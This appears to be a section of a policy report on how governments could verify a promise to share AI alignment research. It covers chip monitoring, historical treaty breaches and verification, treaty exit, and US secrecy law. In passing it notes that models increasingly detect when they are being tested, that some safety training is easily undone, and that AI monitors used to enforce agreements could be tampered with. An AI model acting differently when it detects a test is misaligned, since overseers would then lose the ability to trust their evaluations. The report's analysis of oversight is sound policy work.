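Computing power is the easiest thing to check, at least when a lot of it is in one place. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what monitors could find under an agreement to control AI chips. They think satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller centres are harder to spot. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

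The threshold of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

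Research can need far fewer chips than this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new algorithms used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Those algorithms mostly made models more capable or cheaper to train, but many alignment experiments probably need as few chips. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large models, so a government would need more chips to be sure a method works, and its research would then be easier to notice.

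Scher lists 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find them. For laboratories that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher favours automated methods, such as an AI system that reads all their code and reports only suspected breaches.

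A duty to share is harder to check than the ban Scher has in mind, under which finding a forbidden experiment is enough to prove a breach. Under a duty to share, the experiment is legal, so an inspector has to show that it produced a result nobody shared, and that result may be an idea a researcher could explain in ten minutes.

When a government publishes a method, its partners can test whether it works as described, but they can't tell whether the government has a better one. Staff exchanges may help, because a visiting researcher hears what colleagues are working on and may notice when they suddenly stop talking about something. But the host government decides which laboratory the visitor sees, and it is unlikely to choose one that is hiding results.

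Some of Scher's mechanisms could be adapted to look for missing results. Laboratories could register each experiment before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials, so that unreported experiments would be easy to notice. Several employees from different departments could sign statements that their laboratory had withheld nothing, though Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

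Inspectors could also test the models themselves. If a country's models became much harder to trick than published methods could explain, its partners would have reason to suspect an unpublished method. Scher suggests a similar test for unexplained gains in capability, but treats a positive result only as a reason to investigate further, partly because models are getting better at detecting tests.

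Whistleblowing may become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project that replaces researchers with AI systems has fewer people who might expose it. Scher expects covert projects will eventually need only computing power, which would make finding hidden data centres even more important.

### A breach that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 on a huge scale. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains why the convention's rules were so weak. Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme was illegal from March 1975, when the convention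 came into force.

The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In his insider account, *Biohazard*, Alibek describes Biopreparat as the hub of the system and says that nearly every important government institution took part. Since the Biological Weapons Convention allowed research, a visitor could have seen dangerous microbes in a laboratory without seeing a clear breach.

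Western governments got an inside account in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes (CISSM 2019), defected to Britain. By then the breach had lasted more than fourteen years. With the payoffs in the example above and one round a year, a promise whose breach takes fourteen years to discover holds only if δ is at least slightly above 0.95, so an ordinary government would cheat even if there were no chance of the race ending.

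Discovery didn't stop the programme. The United States and Britain protested in March 1990, and according to Leitenberg their leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times over the next sixteen months. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, and Russia agreed that September to open its military sites. Talks on how to do so ended in 1996 without result. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

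In the repeated game, a cheat loses its partner's cooperation once the partner finds out. Here the partner had little cooperation to withdraw, because the United States had ended its own weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and a threat to restart it would not have been very believable. If a government publishes its alignment research because it considers this good policy, its threat to stop would be similarly hard to believe.

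Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and the officials who had run the programme kept their jobs under Yeltsin. Even a leader who wanted to keep a promise to share alignment research might not know what his own agencies were holding back.

False suspicion can also do damage, because a government that believes its partner is cheating has less reason to keep its own promise. For more than a year after the United States ended its programme, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception didn't cause the Soviet breach.

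### An experiment in checking

The United States and the Soviet Union did much better with nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over verification delayed its ratification for years. The dispute arose partly because the Americans were estimating the size of Soviet explosions from a distance. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argue in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the Americans failed to allow for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, so they overestimated the Soviet explosions and wrongly claimed cheating. In the repeated game, a false alarm like this would end cooperation for good.

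In 1987 the two governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, and they decided to settle the dispute by experiment. Each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both sides measured it there to compare the accuracy of their methods (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). They carried out the first test in Nevada in August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method, was effective and not intrusive (statement, Reagan Library, 1988).

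The treaty came into force in December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with its ratification, and notes that the two countries had never before agreed to share data about their test programmes. The improvement in relations since Gorbachev came to power also contributed. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought meeting American nuclear physicists had mattered more than developing the measurements.

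The scientists had an easier task than AI inspectors would have. A large underground explosion shakes the ground far away, and the two sides only had to agree on how to measure its size. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and a result that a government never discloses is even harder to count. But two countries could use the same approach for computing power. Each could let the other test monitoring tools at one of its data centres, with some of the work there deliberately disguised, to find out how often the tools were wrong. They could do this before either made a promise that depended on the tools.

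### Devices to record, penalise or enforce

Engineers are already working on tools of this kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record all traffic into and out of a data centre as timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The owner could later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. If it did, the inspector could be satisfied that the data centre had done no other work.

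Such a record could also help enforce a duty to share. A government could keep an experiment secret for now but could not later deny that it had taken place. However, inspectors would have to work out whether the experiment had led to a useful method, and they would have no record from a data centre they didn't know about.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, since the technology is ready and there are precedents in other fields. But visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of auditing would include short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring, and the paper cites a judgement that these methods are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Governments would need that level against a cheat as determined as the Soviet Union,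 because it is the one designed to detect active deception.

Another approach is to increase the penalty for a breach. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise differs from a promise to share, but it faces the same difficulties. A penalty that would hurt a country today may matter little once AI has made the country much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The people who made the promise may also lose office or change their minds (the type shift problem).

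Patell and Guest consider public pledges too weak on their own, because a country that had become dominant might not care about its reputation. Spending a lot of money as a sign of good faith wouldn't help either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount if this kept its rivals quiet until it was ready to act.

Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be very valuable to deter a country that expected to dominate the world, and such a country might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the US government is very unlikely to accept it today.

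A deposit also works only if somebody discovers the breach. In the earlier example with h = 0.3, if a government loses a deposit F as soon as its partner finds out, cheating brings an additional loss of δ^L · F. The promise holds without a deposit if discovery takes one round, but if it takes four, the deposit must be worth about 18.6, more than six times what a government gets from a round in which both sides share. Governments might find it cheaper to improve detection than to increase the deposit.

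AI might help governments bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could carry out commitments that depend on complex conditions, though it warns that the same ability could be used for extortion and brinkmanship. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which agents run AI companies and commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. It also notes that the user could defeat the commitment by shutting the agent down.

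For alignment research, this could mean an AI system that reads everything in both countries' laboratories and releases whatever the agreement covers. It would deal directly with undisclosed results, and the laboratories wouldn't have to show their other secrets to foreign inspectors. But each government would need to be sure that the system followed the agreement and that the other side hadn't tampered with it. Patell and Guest point out that developers still can't reliably make AI systems refuse certain requests, and that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the usual training. Governments would therefore need better alignment methods before they could trust such a system.

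Simpler devices could be useful even if a government can switch them off, because its partners would notice at once that a monitor had stopped reporting, so L would be very short. But this is true only of laboratories that have a monitor, and a government that meant to cheat would do its secret work somewhere else.

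## What treaties and pledges have made governments do

Governments keep many promises that no inspector could fully check, but they may have acted the same way without promising. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether the promises themselves change what governments do, and the same question applies to any promise to share alignment research.

### How a treaty binds, and how a state leaves

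The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains most of the rules on when a treaty binds a government. A government usually signs a treaty first, which obliges it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It must carry out the treaty once it has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. Ratifying means formally confirming consent, after any approval the government's own law requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. A treaty typically enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it.

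That last step can stop a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. An AI treaty that required both countries to ratify before it took effect would give each a veto. Without that requirement, it could take effect sooner but would at first bind only countries with less advanced AI.

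Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith. But most modern treaties have an exit clause, which says how a state may leave and how much notice it must give:

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The state must explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
| New START (US-Russian nuclear arms) | 3 months | The same |
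| Landmine treaty | 6 months | The state must give its reasons, and can't leave during an armed conflict in which it is fighting |
| UN climate convention | 1 year | None after the first three years |

The state that wants to leave decides for itself whether its supreme interests are under threat. North Korea interpreted even the notice period loosely. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all, with one day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

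Under the Vienna Convention, a country may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no such clause. The United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, provided it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current year. It left in January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid, and the WHO had no way to collect the money.

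In the repeated game described earlier, a cheat gains by taking its partner's methods while hiding its own. A government that gives notice that it will leave can't gain this way, because it must keep sharing until the notice period ends, and its partners can prepare to stop too. A government that wanted to cheat would do better to stay in the agreement and break it secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments that leave openly have more often decided that the agreement no longer suits them.

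An exit clause weakens most treaties more than it weakens a duty to publish. A country that leaves an arms treaty can rebuild the weapons it destroyed, but a government that stops sharing research can only withhold later discoveries, because its rivals have already read the earlier ones.

### Whether compliance shows that a treaty works

In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally obey the treaties they join. Governments negotiate treaties to serve their own interests, so the terms tend to suit them. Officials also find it easier to follow an established rule than to decide each time whether following it benefits them, and governments feel some obligation to keep their word. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. They recommend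 clearer rules, regular reports and practical help, and regard sanctions as costly and rarely useful.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept much of this record, but argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states comply so often because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs heavier punishment to hold.

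The repeated game shows why. In the earlier example, where cheating was discovered after one round, a government would keep its promise if it put a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. Suppose the two governments instead agree to share only testing protocols. Mutual sharing is then worth 2 per round instead of 3, cheating is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and mutual withholding is still worth 1. The required weight falls to (2.5 − 2) / (2.5 − 1), or about 0.33. A government that saw an even chance of the race ending each round had a weight of 0.475, so it would keep this shallow promise but break the deep one. If it signed only the shallow one, it would comply perfectly while sharing very little.

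New START partly fits this argument. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and gave them seven years to comply. When it came into force in February 2011, Russia was already below the limit, with 1,537, while the United States had 1,800 and had to cut. For Russia, the treaty mainly required openness. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections of each other's sites, which neither would probably have allowed without an agreement.

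### A test on monetary rules

Two studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate a treaty's effect from the motives of the governments that accept it. Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade or run several exchange rates at once. Members can join without accepting these duties and stay under a transitional rule for as long as they like, so researchers can compare governments that have accepted them with those that haven't, and the same government before and after accepting.

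Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, allowed for economic conditions and found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments. Governments were also more likely to accept the article if others in their region had done so, and to comply with it if others in the region complied. Simmons concluded that governments were protecting their reputations, since a breach would suggest to investors and other governments that they didn't respect rules.

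In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether the treaty had constrained these governments or whether those that accepted it were already likely to comply. She points out that the IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Governments that accepted it may also have had more political will to keep payments free, which economic statistics would not record. She therefore estimated the decision to accept and the later behaviour together, in a model that allowed unmeasured causes to influence both. Most of the apparent effect of acceptance disappeared, and she concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

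In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins replied by matching governments that had accepted Article VIII with similar governments that hadn't. They still found an effect. But researchers can match governments only on what they can measure, so differences in political will could still explain the result. Von Stein's result also depends on assumptions about how the unmeasured causes work. Accepting Article VIII may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than a simple comparison suggests.

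The first governments to accept a duty to publish alignment research would probably be those that already publish it. Asking governments to sign could still be useful, because if one refused terms that would barely burden an open country, its partners would learn something about what it intended to keep secret.

### Where treaties have worked

The largest review of treaty evaluations gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). It found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security generally did not.

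Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that might improve results in those weaker fields. They also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments expected of one another, and less through slow legal processes. This is somewhat encouraging for nonbinding arrangements, which can change expectations without a court.

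These averages over fields can hide individual successes, and researchers have evaluated only a small share of the world's treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and production of the worst of them almost stopped. The protocol bans trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and a fund pays developing countries to switch. When Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members offered money to convert its factories and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia closed its production lines by the end of 2000. Chayes and Chayes could cite the money in support of their view, and Downs and colleagues could cite the trade restrictions in support of theirs, but it is hard to say which did more.

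An agreement to share alignment research would fall among the fields where treaties have had poor results, unless its members tied it to trade. They could, for example, sell advanced AI chips only to countries that published their alignment methods. That would put real pressure on countries that needed foreign chips, but very little on the United States, which controls much of the supply and would have to impose most of the penalties.

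### How often governments leave

Governments sometimes withdraw from treaties openly, though this is uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted over 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 from about 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. He argues that exit clauses work partly as insurance. More governments join, and they promise more, if they know they can leave a treaty that turns out badly. Making exit too easy has the opposite effect, because governments don't want to make sacrifices for partners who may soon leave.

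*Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) studied international organisations rather than treaties and found about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when others had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause. Like the high rate of compliance, the low number of exits is weak evidence that commitments constrain governments, since a government has little reason to leave an organisation that requires nothing of it.

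The landmine treaty required its members to give up their mines. Finland joined in 2012 and had destroyed more than a million by the end of 2015. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland and other countries near Russia decided they wanted mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Ukraine couldn't lawfully leave while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and several members objected.

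The treaty had bound Finland by any reasonable standard, and Finland complied until it withdrew. But it withdrew once its leaders thought they might need the weapon. A duty to share alignment research could fail in the same way: governments could publish as required for years, then withdraw after giving notice as soon as a rival came close to a decisive advantage.

New START ended without anyone using its exit clause. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would stay within the limits, and the United States then stopped sending Russia much of the data the treaty required. The treaty had therefore lost most of its checks three years before it expired in February 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* notes that it was the last nuclear treaty between the two countries. In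 November their leaders and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they set no deadline and did not commit to a new treaty. Vladimir Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to bdnews24's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations system. Many of the UN bodies have no separate membership to give up, so withdrawing from them meant ending American participation and funding. The UN climate convention does have members, and it requires a year's notice, so the United States can't leave before January 2027. The administration had already announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and that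 withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

The United States had already left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Other countries can still benefit from an agreement with the United States, but they would be unwise to count on it lasting longer than one presidency. Congress can make leaving harder. A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way if enough members supported it.

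### Pledges that changed something

A pledge can sometimes achieve more than a treaty, and faster. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and withdraw all short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Without a treaty or agreed inspections, the two sides went on to take thousands of weapons out of service.

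Neither leader wanted Soviet weapons scattered among new countries as the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev might therefore have withdrawn some of them without any American offer, though probably not so many or so quickly. Outsiders could never confirm what Russia did with its share, and American officials later doubted that it had kept the whole promise.

A government could start an exchange of alignment research in the same way, by publishing some of its methods and inviting its rival to match them. This would not require ratification, and the government could stop publishing if its rival did not reciprocate. The approach would work best with methods the government was willing to give away, because it could not take them back.

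### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The agreements between Washington and Beijing are pledges too. None of them needed ratification, and either government could drop them without notice. They stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Agreement | In writing? | In operation? | Covers alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (September) | Yes, in each government's own text | First session held in September | Perhaps, if the two sides exchange testing methods |
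| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Yes, in each government's own text | Neither side has said so | No |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI (November) | No joint text | No known procedure | No |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September texts side by side. They are almost the same but use different names for the subject. According to The Korea Times, the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Given this difference, the two governments may also find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

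The dialogue is for exchanging views and doesn't oblige anyone to hand over a method. The closest thing to shared alignment research is the exchange of testing practices that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech he expected. VOA reports that experts don't expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation at all, and that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's lead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* recounts that in September he was even reluctant to add new guardrails.

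China's commerce ministry placed the AI dialogue with the US under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Linking the dialogue to trade could help, since Hoffman and colleagues found that trade agreements work better than most treaties, and negotiators could exchange a concession on AI safety for one on tariffs. But disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt the dialogue.

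Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as one possible trigger. As of 5 December, neither side had announced whether the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

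Governments may stop using even a working channel when relations are bad. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several rounds of military talks, including meetings under an agreement on safety at sea. Those meetings have resumed, most recently in Shanghai in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The same article describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing military accidents, which it attributes partly to disagreement among American officials. An AI channel would be most valuable in the kind of crisis that led China to cancel the earlier talks.

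The November understanding on military AI is the weakest of the three. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the public knows of it mainly through Bessent. In the CNBC interview that Reuters reported, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much narrower, since a drone that chose its own targets in a small skirmish would break only the first.

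China's account was even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions or testing methods. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included that in its published account of the meeting. The newer understanding covers more kinds of force than the earlier one, but the governments have put less of it in writing.

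The full text of the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on the same day doesn't mention AI, though some reports said it included a pledge to cooperate on it. Newsbomb printed the text in Greek in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026).

All of this is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. None of the three agreements requires a government to disclose anything it has discovered about alignment. Shallow agreements can deepen, though, and the incident channel would at least give the two sides practice in telling each other about failures. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

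Britain's foreign intelligence chief, Blaise Metreweli, said in December that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI (Associated Press, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead*, 2026). She also proposed that governments work together to assess the safety of AI systems, which would come closer to shared alignment research than anything Washington and Beijing have put in writing.

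### A draft treaty with a costly exit

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would require governments to change a great deal. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would stop training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, register all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, and let inspectors check how the chips were used. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

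Its duties are mostly prohibitions, so it would do less for sharing than its ambition suggests. It could even hinder sharing, because officials enforcing a research ban would have to decide whether to publish the next method like RLHF as a safety advance or suppress it as dangerous.

The draft's exit terms are stricter than those of most arms treaties. A member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. During that year it must help the other members ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. If it refused, they could take measures against it. In effect, these terms would stop a country that left from returning to the race. That removes the main reason for leaving, but it also makes a government that values its freedom to race unlikely to sign.

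A treaty on sharing could use a milder version. A departing government would keep publishing during its notice period and, before it left, hand over every alignment result it had reached as a member. This would stop a government from holding back its best work because it planned to leave, but only if its partners could tell whether the final delivery was complete. Missing results would be as hard to detect then as at any other time.

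## National law, secrecy and the exemptions for national security

A government's own judges, auditors and legislators have legal powers that no treaty partner has, sometimes including the power to search its laboratories for missing results. Officials who defy them can lose their budgets or their jobs. The main weakness of this oversight is that the executive usually decides what is secret, even when the secret is about its own conduct.

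### What domestic watchdogs can force into the open

Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. But the act exempts properly classified information, trade secrets, and anything another statute protects. An agency could therefore withhold an alignment method that it had classified or received in confidence from a company. Judges may read disputed records in private, though they seldom overrule an agency on what would harm national security.

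Courts sometimes accept a government's claim of secrecy without reading the document in question. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force claimed that the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading it. Decades later the Air Force declassified the report, which described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment.

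People who sue over a secret programme also have to show that it affected them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had spied on them. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about another programme, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The leak made it possible to challenge that programme in court, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled it illegal. Congress voted to end it within a month.

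Inspectors general can demand their departments' records and report to Congress. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry that involves intelligence or war plans, but must then explain why to Congress. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors. Donald Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the removals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Congress can also refuse to fund a program. In 2003 it defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching huge amounts of personal data. A classified annex to the same law let parts of the work continue, and journalists later reported that some of it had moved to the NSA.

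The congressional intelligence committees are probably best placed to discover that an agency is withholding alignment research, because their members can see classified work, but they can't easily tell anyone else about it. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would anger the public, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining it. The public learned from Edward Snowden's leaks two years later what Wyden had meant.

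A statute can take the decision to release a secret away from the agency that holds it. In 1992 Congress created an independent board to review records on the assassination of President Kennedy. Agencies had to justify each secret they wanted to keep, and only the president could overrule the board. Congress could set up a similar board for alignment research, with security-cleared experts and deadlines of months. But agencies would resist it more strongly, because the Kennedy records were already about thirty years old and a new AI method might still give the country an advantage.

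### Britain's lost nuclear partnership

A legislature can also stop a government from sharing, as Britain learned in 1946. Britain led research on an atomic bomb early in the Second World War. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that the bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the American government to start a full programme. The Americans proposed a joint project that autumn, but the British hesitated. By the end of 1942 the American programme was far larger, and Franklin Roosevelt approved a policy of telling the British only what they could use during the war.

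Winston Churchill regained Britain's partnership with the United States at Quebec in August 1943. He and Roosevelt agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to tell third parties about the work. Scientists working in the same field would exchange information fully, but sharing the design of large plants would need separate arrangements. Churchill let Roosevelt decide what commercial benefits Britain should have after the war. British scientists then joined the American project, including its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

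In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an aide-mémoire, a short record of their agreement, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They promised "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, until both sides agreed to end it.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew of this promise. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials couldn't find their copy of the aide-mémoire, and the British had to send them one. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had taken "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, to mean equipment for ships. A few congressional leaders had learned about the bomb in 1944, when the army needed their help to hide its cost in the budget, but they didn't learn about the promises to Britain.

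In November 1945 Harry Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. When Britain asked for help with its own atomic energy plant, Truman replied that the statement had never covered such help.

Congress was meanwhile writing a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the arrest of a British physicist connected with it, made legislators more anxious about protecting secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 restricted nearly all information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. It also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It made no exception for Britain. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, had protested to Truman in June, but his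 diplomats could hardly use the relevant documents to lobby Congress because both governments were keeping them secret.

Congress therefore broke Roosevelt's promise unintentionally. Roosevelt had made the promise on his own authority, and Congress could still legislate on the same subject. Even a ratified treaty wouldn't have given Britain a legal remedy in American courts, because the Supreme Court had settled in the 1880s that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. But ratification would have made senators aware that the new statute would break the promise.

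Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, had told him the Act would not have passed if senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon said this years later, and the spy scare would have worried senators anyway. When Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, told leading senators about the agreement in May 1947, they were appalled that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. In January 1948, Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have more of the available uranium in return for a limited exchange of information. If Roosevelt had consulted Congress in 1943, Britain might have got a weaker promise that lasted longer.

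Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress to change the law. In July 1958 Congress agreed to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own, which in practice meant Britain. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement a day later, and in 2024 they removed the expiry date from its main temporary provisions. This second promise has lasted for more than sixty years, probably because Congress had authorised it and Britain by then had its own designs to offer.

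A president who promised today to share alignment research would face the same difficulty, though Congress would be more likely to know about the promise. Since 1972 the executive has had to send Congress the text of international agreements, and a 2022 law extended this to the more important nonbinding ones. Classified texts go to committees in secret. A statute authorising the sharing would best protect a foreign partner, because a later Congress would have to repeal it openly.

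### Research that stays open unless someone classifies it

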